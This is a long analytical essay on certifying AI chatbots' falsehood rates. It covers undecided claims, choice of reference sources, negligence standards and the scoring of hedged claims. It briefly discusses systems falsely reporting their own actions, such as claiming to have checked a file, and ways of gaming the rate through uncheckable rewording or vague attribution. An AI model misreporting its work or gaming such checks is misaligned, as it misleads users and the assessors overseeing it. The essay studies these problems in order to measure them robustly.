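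Most predictions will turn out true or false, but often only after the certificate has appeared. If the predicted date falls before scoring, the assessor can wait for the outcome. For the rest, Evans and colleagues suggest comparing the prediction with the evaluators' own best estimate. For a prediction about the weather on a particular day next year, for instance, evaluators can look at what is typical for the area. This tests whether the prediction was reasonable when it was made, given how confidently the system stated it, but a reasonable prediction can still turn out false. A simpler rule for a falsehood rate is to leave out predictions that nobody can settle in time and report how many there were. Claims about existing forecasts stay in, because a checker can find out today whether a central bank expects inflation to fall.

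Researchers disagree about whether to include conditionals. Niwa and colleagues exclude them, giving the example "If such an incident really did occur, the truth will come to light." But *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt that classes claims of the form "if X were to happen, then Y would occur" as verifiable. Excluding all conditionals would be a mistake in medicine, where much of the important information is conditional. "If you take ibuprofen with lisinopril, your blood pressure can rise" describes an effect doctors have already observed in patients. The assessor should keep a conditional whenever existing evidence could support or contradict the connection it states.

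### Statements about the system's own actions

Chatbots that can use tools also report on their own work. "I checked the file" is a factual claim, and a user who believes it may not check the file themselves. Niwa and colleagues exclude statements about the speaker's own position, abilities and limits, which makes sense when annotators can consult only web pages. An assessor with access to the system's logs can check whether many of these statements are true.

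If the log shows that the system opened the file and received its contents, the system at least read the file, though whether it checked the file properly may need a closer look. If the log records every action and contains no attempt to open the file, the claim is false. But a missing entry proves nothing if the log is incomplete. The assessor can test this by having the system open a few files and confirming that each one appears. The system must also be unable to alter the log. Rhodes similarly says that automatic checks on AI agents should rely on records that the agent cannot write to.

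The assessor can check "I can't search the web" against the system's settings. "I'm glad that helped" is better treated as a courtesy and left out of the count, since there is no accepted way to test it. Explanations such as "I recommended paracetamol because of your blood pressure" are harder to judge, because a log of actions doesn't show why the system chose its words. Without other evidence, the assessor should leave them undecided.

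A promise such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" is a prediction about something the system partly controls. Evans and colleagues suggest treating a broken promise as negligent unless something unexpected made it much harder to keep. If the system cannot send reminders, the assessor can count the promise as false immediately.

### Four treatments of unverifiable claims

Checkers also differ on whether a lack of evidence counts against a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), which examines encyclopedia articles written by a language model, tells its checker never to call a claim refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it, since this would inflate the rate of false claims. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the claim and groups a substantive absence of evidence with contradiction. It labels claims "uncertain"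 when relevant evidence exists but doesn't settle them. This may suit a reader deciding which scientific claims to accept, but a rate based on these labels would measure how often claims lack adequate support, rather than how often they are false.

If a source would have recorded an event, the lack of a record is evidence that the event did not happen. Niwa and colleagues accept the claim that Japan's weather agency has not made a certain announcement if none of the collected pages mentions one. Statement 6, that ibuprofen's discoverer told nobody for a week, also denies that something happened. But a remark to a friend might not have been written down, so the lack of a record leaves the statement undecided.

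Suppose the reference standard supports 80 of 100 eligible claims, contradicts 5 and leaves 15 undecided. The assessor can drop the undecided claims, count them as false, report them as a separate rate, or give a lower and an upper bound on the falsehood rate. The table shows the result of each option for this example and for the 1,738 eligible claims in Niwa and colleagues' data, of which 929 were supported, 250 refuted and 559 undecided.

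| Treatment | Invented example | Niwa and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 5 of 85, or 5.9% | 250 of 1,179, or 21.2% |
| Count them as false | 20 of 100, or 20% | 809 of 1,738, or 46.5% |
| Report them separately | 5% contradicted, 15% undecided | 14.4% contradicted, 32.2% undecided |
| Give bounds | 5% to 20% | 14.4% to 46.5% |

Niwa and colleagues used answers from 2023 and 2024 models to questions drawn from misleading posts, so these figures don't describe current chatbots in ordinary use. But they show that the treatment of undecided claims can more than double the falsehood rate.

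Dropping the undecided claims gives the right figure for the whole sample only if they are false as often as the decided ones. They are probably false more often. Abu Ahmad and colleagues cite several studies in which models made more errors on obscure subjects, where a checker is also less likely to find evidence. Dropping undecided claims also rewards vagueness. If a developer trains the system to reword its five contradicted claims so that nobody can check them, the rate falls from 5.9 percent to zero. Invented claims that were always uncheckable are also left out of the rate.

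Counting undecided claims as false removes this reward but also penalises obscure true claims. Suppose the 15 undecided claims are correct details from a parish archive that the assessor has never seen. The system could reduce its rate from 20 to 5.9 percent by leaving them out, and its users would lose 15 facts. Evans and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI systems come to understand some subjects better than their evaluators. If evaluators penalise claims they cannot verify, users lose the benefit of that understanding, but if evaluators assume those claims are correct, the system can lie freely.

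Defamation law often favors the speaker when the truth is uncertain. In *Milkovich*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on an earlier ruling that people who sue the media over matters of public concern must prove the statement false. In that ruling, the Court accepted that this would protect some falsehoods that nobody could disprove, because requiring publishers to prove the truth would deter them from speaking. There is less reason to give a chatbot this protection. Evans and colleagues argue that strict standards may have fewer drawbacks for AI systems than for people, partly because society may see less need to protect an AI system's right to lie.

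A separate rate for undecided claims makes both kinds of manipulation easier to see. When the developer rewords the five contradicted claims, the contradicted share falls to zero, but the undecided share rises from 15 to 20 percent. Upper and lower bounds contain the same information, though neither bound is safe to use alone. Adding ten uncheckable inventions would increase the total to 110 claims, which would reduce the lower bound from 5 to 4.5 percent and raise the upper bound to 27.3 percent. A 1 percent limit on the upper bound would be very strict, because undecided claims would also have to stay below 1 percent, and systems might pass only by sticking to facts that are easy to look up.

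If the verdicts on the decided claims are correct, the share of false claims in the sample must lie between the bounds. A range based on disagreement between checkers isn't guaranteed to contain the true share. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two automatic checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a tool that uses Reddit discussions to answer questions. Both checkers marked the same 8.7 percent of claims as unsupported, and at least one marked 31.1 percent as unsupported. The true share could lie outside that range if the checkers made the same mistakes.

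For most certificates, it seems best to publish the contradicted and undecided shares with the bounds, and to set a limit for each share. An assessor who finds the range too wide can research a random sample of the undecided claims more thoroughly. Suppose that of 1,000 claims, 50 are contradicted and 150 are undecided, and the assessor investigates 50 of the undecided ones. If 8 prove false, 32 prove true and 10 remain undecided, then between 16 and 36 percent of that sample is false. If the same holds for all 150, they add between 24 and 54 falsehoods to the original 50. The range narrows from 5–20 percent to 7.4–10.4 percent, before allowing for sampling error.

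## Choosing the standard of truth

Researching the undecided claims narrows the range only if the verdicts on the other claims are right. Those verdicts come from the reference standard, so its error rate has to be well below the certificate's limit. Suppose 10 of a system's 1,000 claims are false, and the reference standard gives the wrong verdict on 1 percent of claims. It will catch nearly all the falsehoods but also reject about 10 of the 990 true claims, so the system's falsehood rate will appear to be 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

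### Truth, support and faithfulness

A checker may be asking whether a claim is true of the world, whether certain named sources support it, or whether it is faithful to a document that the user gave the system. The answers can differ for a single claim. Statement 3 of the ibuprofen answer, which puts the drug's first British sale in 1974, is false. If the assessor's named source were a pharmacology textbook that explains how ibuprofen works but not its history, the textbook would neither support nor contradict the statement. If the user had pasted in a magazine article containing the same mistake and asked for a summary, the statement would be faithful to the article.

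| Question | What the checker consults | Verdict on "It first went on sale in Britain in 1974" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true of the world? | Any good evidence, such as sales records | False, because sales began in 1969 |
| Do the named sources support it? | The textbook | Undecided, because the textbook gives no date |
| Is it faithful to the document? | The magazine article | Faithful |

If the system had changed the date to 1969 without comment, the claim would have been true but unfaithful to the article.

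A certified falsehood rate should count claims that are false, whether or not a source supports them, because users who rely on a claim need it to be true. Faithfulness to sources is a reasonable target for a tool that summarises documents its users already trust, but the assessor shouldn't call the result a falsehood rate. Checking either truth or faithfulness requires sources, but only an assessor checking truth can treat them as evidence and overrule a mistaken one.

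Researchers have built benchmarks for all three. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) aim for truth of the world, or as near to it as the scientific literature allows. Their benchmark has 944 sentences from 20 research reports written by AI systems, and a checker must judge each sentence against the wider literature. They argue that checking only the sources a report cites would miss claims without citations and would accept claims whose sources are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

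CitizenQuery-UK, Majithia and colleagues' benchmark of 22,066 questions about British government services, measures source support. The named source is the government website gov.uk, and models must answer without seeing the relevant page. SEER, which has models copy out emotional passages, measures faithfulness, because an accurate copy passes even if the passage is untrue.

### What each standard covers and where it goes wrong

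| Standard | Coverage | Typical error | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encyclopedia | Well-known people, places and events | Leaves true details undecided | Its editors, including those with a stake in an article |
| Open web search | Almost any subject, but mostly free pages | Takes a widely copied mistake as confirmation | Anyone who publishes pages; the search company |
| Expert panel | A narrow field in depth | Overlooks errors in long texts | Whoever chooses and pays the experts |
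| Official body | Its own rules, rates and statistics | Goes out of date | The government of the day |
| Fact-checkers' verdicts | Claims that attracted public attention | Applies an old verdict to a claim that has since changed | Funders, and whoever selects the claims |
| Another AI system with tools | Almost any subject, at low cost | Rejects true claims if it can't find the evidence | Its developer, who may also sell the tested system |

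Even a good encyclopedia contains many claims that readers cannot easily trace. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check claims in Wikipedia articles about people. About 19 percent of the claims in the introductions had no support in the rest of the article, and about 27 percent of the claims checked in the main text had no support in the cited sources the researchers could open. Many of these claims are probably true, since articles often rely on printed books and paywalled pages.

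Checkers that search the web have the same difficulty with paywalls. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether the references in a scientific manuscript support its claims. The tool sometimes retrieved only the free first pages of a source and returned "Not Supported" instead of warning that it couldn't read the rest.

The web also contains invented documents. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) examines how misleading material leads AI research tools to false conclusions. It includes instructions for a model that judges whether a document's main claim is real, and these would suit any checker that searches the web. The model must search for the specific figures and named studies, cross-check the publisher, and be suspicious of web addresses that merely look plausible. Evans and colleagues expected AI systems to write most of the web's text eventually. If that happens, a search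 may find only another model's copy of the same mistake.

Experts can miss many errors when they check difficult claims alone. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports in fields where they had published, and let them choose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest, and the experts judged only 60.8 percent of these correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims contained a deliberate error, so rejecting every hidden claim would have scored about 80 percent. The experts must have accepted many of the planted errors, though they may have done better on ordinary claims, most of which were sound.

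An official body has unusual authority over its own rules. The British government sets the weekly rate of Child Benefit, so gov.uk is unlikely to be wrong about it unless the page is out of date. The site is a worse standard for whether a policy works, because the government has an interest in the answer. Turning official pages into reference answers can also introduce errors. Majithia and colleagues had a language model write their questions and answers from 2,781 gov.uk pages, and three annotators reviewed a sample of 100. The researchers warn that policy changes will make the answers outdated.

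Snopes's and PolitiFact's verdicts were highly consistent when compared, but fact-checkers cover only claims that somebody thought worth checking. They have probably checked few, if any, of the ten statements about ibuprofen.

AI checkers can check every claim, but their quality varies widely. In Huang and colleagues' tests, SAFE and VeriScore, which judge claims from search snippets, agreed with the benchmark's labels for 55.9 and 52.5 percent of claims. DeepFact-Eval, an agent that consults whole documents, agreed for 83.4 percent with the same underlying model and for 87.2 percent with GPT-5. But both versions of the agent had helped the experts revise those labels, so these figures may overstate its accuracy.

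False rejections are a particular danger for a certificate. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore, two people labelled 300 claims, balanced between ones the checker had accepted and ones it had rejected. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the accepted claims but only 65 percent of the rejected ones. At these rates, a balanced sample would contain 35 supported claims that VeriScore rejected for every 97 that it accepted. If it rejected the same share of a faultless system's claims, and the assessor counted every rejection as a falsehood, that system would appear to have a falsehood rate of about 27 percent.

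### When only the source changes

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, measured how much the choice of source matters. They gave language models the same claims with evidence from Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of biomedical research) or Google, and compared the models' verdicts with the labels in four existing datasets. The table shows how often Llama 405B, the largest of the five models, gave the right label.

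| Claims | Wikipedia | PubMed | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research (SciFact) | 44.7% | 59.3% | 58.0% | 59.7% |
| Public health (PubHealth) | 35.3% | 32.4% | 55.9% | 55.7% |
| Social and political controversies (AVeriTeC) | 34.0% | 27.3% | 44.4% | 57.4% |
| Politicians' and other public statements (LIAR) | 25.6% | 20.3% | 41.5% | 32.0% |

Replacing Wikipedia with Google raised accuracy by 10 to 21 percentage points. At least that share of verdicts must have changed, and probably more, because some right verdicts will have become wrong. Combining the sources helped a great deal with the social and political controversies but made verdicts on the LIAR statements worse. LIAR's labels are fact-checkers' verdicts, so part of Google's lead may come from finding the fact-checkers' own articles. These are older models and their accuracy is poor. A better model would make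 fewer mistakes with the same evidence, but it still couldn't check a politician's voting record using PubMed, which covers biomedical research.

Other changes to the standard have effects of a similar size. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the claims in biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, scores fell by about twenty points. Up to a third of the labels changed when they had a different model regrade short answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

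The source matters even more under a rule like the one in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, which treats missing evidence as refutation. Removing books from a library could then cause true claims to be counted as false.

A certificate should therefore list the sources for each subject in order of priority, with the date the assessor consulted each one. For the ibuprofen answer, the sources might be current prescribing guidance for the medical claims and company or regulatory records for the launch dates. The assessor can also check a sample of claims against a second standard and publish the share of verdicts that change.

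### Counting only negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues would penalise only negligent falsehoods, so errors that no AI system could have been expected to recognise would not count. Evaluators would first judge whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false, then whether a contemporary AI system should have known this.

Evans and colleagues call the first stage the ground-truth process. The evaluators use everything they know when they judge a statement, including facts discovered after the system made it. They also consider context, such as how confidently the system expressed itself. The developer and the system can present evidence in the statement's favour. The evaluators publish detailed reasons in at least some cases, and they treat many judgements as provisional so that they can correct them later. A full investigation of every statement would be too expensive, so cheaper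 methods predict its result, and the evaluators keep the full process for cases where the prediction is uncertain or someone will pay for it.

In the first of two proposals for the second stage, evaluators put other AI systems in the same situation and compare what they write. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that sells hats and states that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The statement is negligent if nearly all similar systems would have been significantly more truthful, or would have admitted that they didn't know. This comparison is difficult in a new field with few similar systems. It also fails if every system has the same incentive to exaggerate and so makes the same false statement. The evaluators could build a truthful hat-selling system for comparison, but they would need to build another for every trade.

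In the second proposal, evaluators give each statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1, and a group of AI systems learns to predict these scores with limited resources. A statement is negligent if both the evaluators and the AI group score it below a threshold, say 0.5. For statement 4, that ibuprofen does not affect blood pressure, the evaluators might give 0.05 and the AI group 0.1, because the effect is in standard references. For statement 3, the evaluators might give 0.02 but the AI group 0.6, if many websites confuse the British launch with the American one. Only statement 4 would be negligent. The AI group can judge hats without knowing how to sell them, but evaluators may find it harder to score single statements consistently than to compare two. Mistakes that all the AI systems share would also not count as negligent.

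Under both proposals, evaluators ask what contemporary AI systems in general could have recognised. If they considered only the abilities of the system being evaluated, a developer could escape blame by releasing a weak system.

The main objection to a negligence standard is that users care whether a claim is false, not whether the system was at fault. Someone who copies statement 3 into an essay gets the date wrong whether or not any AI system could have detected the error. The count also depends on other companies' systems. Suppose 30 of a system's 1,000 claims are false and the comparison systems would detect 12 of them, which gives a negligent-falsehood rate of 1.2 percent. If the comparison systems improve and would detect 24 of the 30 a year later, the rate doubles to 2.4 percent even though the tested system hasn't changed.

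Evans and colleagues can reply that the doubling is intended. They want the required level of truthfulness to rise as AI improves, so that a mistake excusable one year becomes negligent the next. They also think it may be unfair to penalise statements that no contemporary system could have recognised as likely to be false. The purpose is still to reduce the number of actual falsehoods.

This seems a good answer for a body that imposes penalties. It is less convincing for a certificate, whose purpose is to inform buyers, not to assign blame. The headline figure should be the plain falsehood rate, though an assessor could add the share of falsehoods that were negligent for regulators.

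### Contested questions and mistaken experts

On some questions, reasonable people confidently disagree and neither side has made an obvious error. Evans and colleagues give the example of how minimum wages affect unemployment. An assessor who scored "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" as true or false would be taking a side, and another assessor could score it the opposite way. It is safer to treat such a claim as undecided, though Evans and colleagues would penalise it as overconfident if stated without caveats and allow it with suitable ones.

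Much of what a chatbot says about minimum wages can still be checked, including the current rate, the result of a particular study, and how economists answered a survey. The assessor should score these claims as usual. Evidence may also settle a more specific version of the contested claim, such as one about a single increase in one state.

Evans and colleagues distinguish questions with ambiguous evidence from those where powerful interests want to influence the verdict. The two overlap for minimum wages but not for the dispute between evolution and intelligent design. The assessor should therefore ask whether the evidence is unclear, rather than whether people are arguing. Otherwise, anyone able to finance a public controversy could have inconvenient facts removed from the count.

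Political groups might also try to control the verdicts. Evans and colleagues describe how officials could appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings then become precedents or influence which AI systems are used in later cases. The bias could outlast the officials who introduced it. To guard against this, Evans and colleagues want evaluators to base verdicts on evidence rather than precedent. They also suggest having several evaluating bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia. Several bodies would be harder for one group to control entirely, but a group would be more likely to capture at least one, and a developer could then seek a certificate from that one.

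Experts can also agree and be wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium caused most of them. An assessor in 1983 who followed the consensus would have marked their explanation false. No rule could have prevented this error without also accepting many bad theories, but the assessor could have dated the verdict and reopened it when new evidence appeared.

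Huang and colleagues built this kind of correction into their benchmark. When an AI checker disagrees with a label, it must submit a new verdict with its reasons. An auditor compares these with the reasons on file, and any accepted change enters the next version of the benchmark before the checker receives a score. Over three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 to 90.9 percent.

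The experts did not simply defer to the AI. They changed their minds about 80 percent of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, but it misled them about 17 percent of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. When both had been wrong, the experts never arrived at the right answer, so this procedure is unlikely to correct a mistake that everyone shares.

### Models that know more than their assessors

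A group of human experts can no longer outperform AI on calculations in theoretical physics, though Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such a group could do so on almost all questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and software tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each.

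The researchers initially marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they looked again and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right. A certificate based on the uncorrected solutions would have counted them as falsehoods.

Faulty reference answers are common in physics tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six widely used benchmarks. In three that draw on existing exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed only four to the model. The others came from wrong reference answers, flawed questions or bad grading. In one case, the grading software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

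On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many disciplines, the same model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the audit. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the physicists kept only 116 of the original 202 questions. For this test and the three based on exercises, they reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so they could not have found wrong answers that were marked correct because they matched a wrong reference answer. The corrected scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

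Appeals against a certificate's verdicts would have the same bias. A developer has reason to challenge only verdicts that a claim is false, so successful appeals could lower the falsehood rate but never raise it. To balance this, the assessor should recheck a random sample of the claims judged true just as carefully.

An assessor who cannot work out an answer may still be able to check one. If a system makes a claim beyond the assessor's knowledge, the assessor can ask for a derivation, the data or a computer-checkable proof, and leave the claim undecided until one of these passes a check. This works well in mathematics and much of physics, but many judgements in history or medicine have no short justification that a less knowledgeable person could follow.

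For claims that people can't check, Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators have AI systems they already trust judge the ones they don't, or verify that the developer used a training method known to produce truthful systems. They think it very unclear whether a system trained to be truthful where people can check it would also be truthful elsewhere. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a falsehood rate measured on claims people can check also holds for claims they can't.

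## Scoring hedged and probabilistic claims

A system may hedge a claim that the evidence clearly shows is false. Statement 5 of the ibuprofen answer is "I think, but am not sure, that the US first approved lisinopril in 1992." The US approved it in 1987, but the wording gave the user a reason to check the date. The falsehood rate for the ten statements is 30 percent if the assessor counts statement 5 as a falsehood along with statements 3 and 4, or 20 percent if the assessor excuses it because of the hedge.

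### What a hedged sentence asserts

A system could express doubt about the date in at least four ways.

| Form | Version of statement 5 | What it asserts | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "There is a 60 percent chance that the US first approved lisinopril in 1992." | The date, with a stated level of confidence | The date, and whether such claims are true about 60 percent of the time |
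| Verbal hedge | "I think, but am not sure, that it was 1992." | The date, with less than full confidence | The date |
| Attributed claim | "Some writers say it was 1992." | That some writers say this | Whether they do, and also the date if the system offers it as its answer |
| Blanket disclaimer | "I can make mistakes. It was 1992." | The date, with full confidence | The date, as an unhedged claim |

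Some words that look like hedges belong to the claim itself. "Lisinopril often causes a dry cough" is about how many patients cough, and removing "often" would change its meaning. A scoring rubric in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) treats such words as part of what a claim asserts, so exceptions don't count against a claim qualified this way. The rubric puts "likely" in the same group, but "likely" usually expresses how sure the speaker is rather than how often something happens.

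Read literally, "I think" describes the system's own state, which an assessor has no good way to check. Evans and colleagues worry that users will take "I think the sun is bright today" as information about the sun while evaluators score it as a statement about the system. They suggest that if users don't learn the difference, evaluators could treat the sentence as a direct claim that the sun is bright, unless the system has clearly ruled out that reading. Treating the hedge as a direct claim suits statement 5, since the user asked about drugs and not about the chatbot's opinions.

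An attributed claim can be true even if the statement it reports is false. But if a user asks when the US approved lisinopril and the whole reply is "Some writers say it was 1992", most users will take 1992 as the answer. The assessor should then score the date as well as the attribution. Otherwise a system could pass by attributing every doubtful claim to unnamed writers, since someone has probably made almost any given claim.

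A blanket disclaimer appears on every answer, so the user can't use it to identify which claims to doubt. It shouldn't change the verdict on any claim. The assessor should also leave it out of the denominator, because counting it would add an easy true claim to every response.

### Four scoring rules

The simplest rule is to strip the hedge and score the content, which makes statement 5 a whole falsehood. The assessor has to preserve the direction of the claim. "It is unlikely that the US approved lisinopril in 1992" becomes "The US did not approve lisinopril in 1992", and a stated probability of 30 percent also counts as a denial. A probability of exactly 50 percent favors neither side, so there is nothing to score as true or false.

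Stripping hedges before scoring is hard to game, because adding a hedge never lowers the rate. But it scores a hedged guess the same as a confident one, so it doesn't reward a system for warning users when it is unsure.

The opposite rule exempts hedged claims, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose something close to it in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They define a hallucination as a confident error and treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider. They argue mainly that models cannot reliably tell which of their answers are wrong, so a model can avoid nearly all errors only by also withholding many correct answers. In their simulation, a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time has to discard 52 percent of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5 percent. If it could separate right from wrong answers as well as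 the best model they found in the literature, it would still discard about 28 percent. If the model can hedge instead, users still get those answers and know to be careful with them.

A compromise is to count a hedged falsehood as a fraction of a falsehood, such as half. Counting statement 5 this way would bring the rate for the ten statements to 25 percent. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) recommends a similar approach for tests of AI models, with larger penalties for confident errors and partial credit for appropriate uncertainty. Some rubrics already work this way. One in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 point out of 5 to a confident answer that is entirely wrong, 2 to an unconfident one and 3 to "I don't know". But the facts don't determine whether the fraction should be a half or a tenth, and a developer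 could lobby for the tenth.

The last rule scores the stated confidence. It gives every claim a cost that depends on how far its confidence was from the truth. The most familiar version is the Brier score,

cost = (p − o)²,

where p is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A false claim held at 90 percent costs 0.9², or 0.81. At 60 percent it costs 0.36. A true claim held at 60 percent costs (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. An unhedged claim, scored as if the system were certain, costs 0 if true and 1 if false.

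The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets the best expected score by stating its real chance of being right. Suppose that 60 percent of a system's claims on some subject are true. If it states them all at 60 percent, the average cost is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. Stating them at 90 percent raises the average to 0.33, and stating them at 50 percent raises it to 0.25. In general, if a share q of the claims are true, the average cost is

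q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. By contrast, suppose the assessor counted a falsehood stated at 60 percent as 0.6 of a falsehood and charged nothing for true claims. The average cost would be (1 − q)p, and the system could always reduce it by sounding less sure.

### Why calibration is a different quantity

A system is calibrated if its claims are true as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, 60 percent of the claims it states with 60 percent confidence should be true. To measure calibration, researchers often group claims by stated confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its claims that are true. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

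A system can have a low calibration error and still state many falsehoods. As Yona and colleagues point out, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated. In 1,000 claims it would state 400 falsehoods, and users could not use its confidence scores to find them. Conversely, if a system states 1,000 claims with 80 percent confidence and 990 are true, its calibration error is 19 percentage points, but only 1 percent of its claims are false.

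The Brier score reflects both calibration and accuracy, but a buyer can't use it to work out how often a system will say something false. An average of 0.05 could come from 1,000 unhedged claims of which 50 were false, or from 1,000 true claims that the system stated with about 78 percent confidence. A certificate could therefore include a Brier score alongside the falsehood rate, but shouldn't use it as a replacement.

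### How people read the words

Few chatbot answers contain percentages, so the assessor would usually have to turn a verbal hedge into a number. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a table for this from earlier psychological studies. It covers 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings each. On a scale from 0 to 1, "impossible" is 0, "toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. If an answer contains several hedges, Duan and colleagues average their values, because earlier research suggests that listeners do the same. If "I think" stood at 70 percent and "not sure" at 50 percent, Statement 5 would have a confidence of 60 percent and a Brier score of 0.36.

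Individuals vary widely around these averages. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. If the claim is false, its Brier score would be 0.03 at 17 percent and 0.79 at 89 percent. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

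Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared language models with an older review of 20 human studies. People in those studies agreed fairly well on most words but disagreed about "possible", which some put near zero and others near 50 percent. Their average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 percent, instead of the 100 percent expected if the words were exact opposites. A system could therefore raise its stated confidence by 15 points just by rewording "It is likely that the drug is safe" as "It is unlikely that the drug is unsafe".

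The 19 models in the study ranked the 11 test expressions in the same order as people did, but gave most of the expressions higher values. For "possible", the models averaged about 51 percent, compared with 37 for people. Petridis and colleagues also describe earlier work in which models rated the same hedge as more confident when they treated the attached statement as true, which people also do, but much less. If an assessor uses a model to rate hedges, the model's factual mistakes could therefore affect the confidence scores. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tries to prevent this by giving its model raters examples scored by people and telling them to judge only the wording.

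A table that assigns probabilities to English hedges may not work in other languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people the openings of AI answers to hard geography questions, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may take them as politeness. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. This supports scoring an unhedged claim as fully confident.

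### Whether models hedge in the right places

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared how sure models sounded with how consistently they answered. After each model answered a question, they sampled 20 more answers and used the share that did not contradict the first as the model's internal confidence. Another model judged how decisive the first answer sounded. The final score is 1 if decisiveness always matches confidence and about 0.5 if a model answers decisively whatever its confidence.

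The five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with ordinary instructions because none of them hedged. When the researchers asked for hedges, the best score rose to 0.70, but the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones firmly.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, showed that training can improve calibration. They first taught a small model, Llama 2 7B, to attach confidence statements to its claims, based on how often each claim appeared in many sampled answers. They then rewarded it when a second model, standing in for a reader, could use its paragraph to make good probability forecasts about related questions. The trained model was about as accurate as versions trained only for accuracy, and much better calibrated. It also improved on biographies, which it had not been trained to write.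 Band and colleagues attribute some of its accuracy gain there to vaguer claims that were still correct, which would also lower a falsehood rate.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 10 datasets and found that asking for hedges helped only slightly. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved the match between their wording and their confidence by up to 61 percent. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even with such a prompt, GPT-5 scored only 0.61 and Gemini-3.1-Pro only 0.70. Two much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters each, reached 0.82 and 0.83 after special training and a rewriting step that put their confidence into words. These scores use a revised version of the 2024 measure, so they are not strictly comparable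 with the older ones.

A model might use "perhaps" in an unusual way but still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* by calculating each model's average internal confidence when it used a given hedge, for 13 models on 11 datasets. The averages for different hedges were close together and shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, a hedge's average on one dataset differed from the model's confidence in new answers by 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on others. Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged answers. Without the unhedged answers, the ranking correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

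All of these comparisons except Band and colleagues' concern the model's internal confidence. A model that gives the same wrong date 20 times is confident and consistent, so hedging would worsen its score. An assessor cares more about whether hedged claims are false more often than unhedged ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) answers this directly for systems built on Qwen and Llama when they relied on their own knowledge.

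| Wording of the answer | Qwen: answers | Qwen: correct | Llama: answers | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

Accuracy fell as the wording became less certain, so the hedges were informative. But the Qwen system's "likely" answers were right only 41.7 percent of the time, which is probably less often than a reader would expect. Two-thirds of the system's answers had no hedge, and about four in ten of those were wrong.

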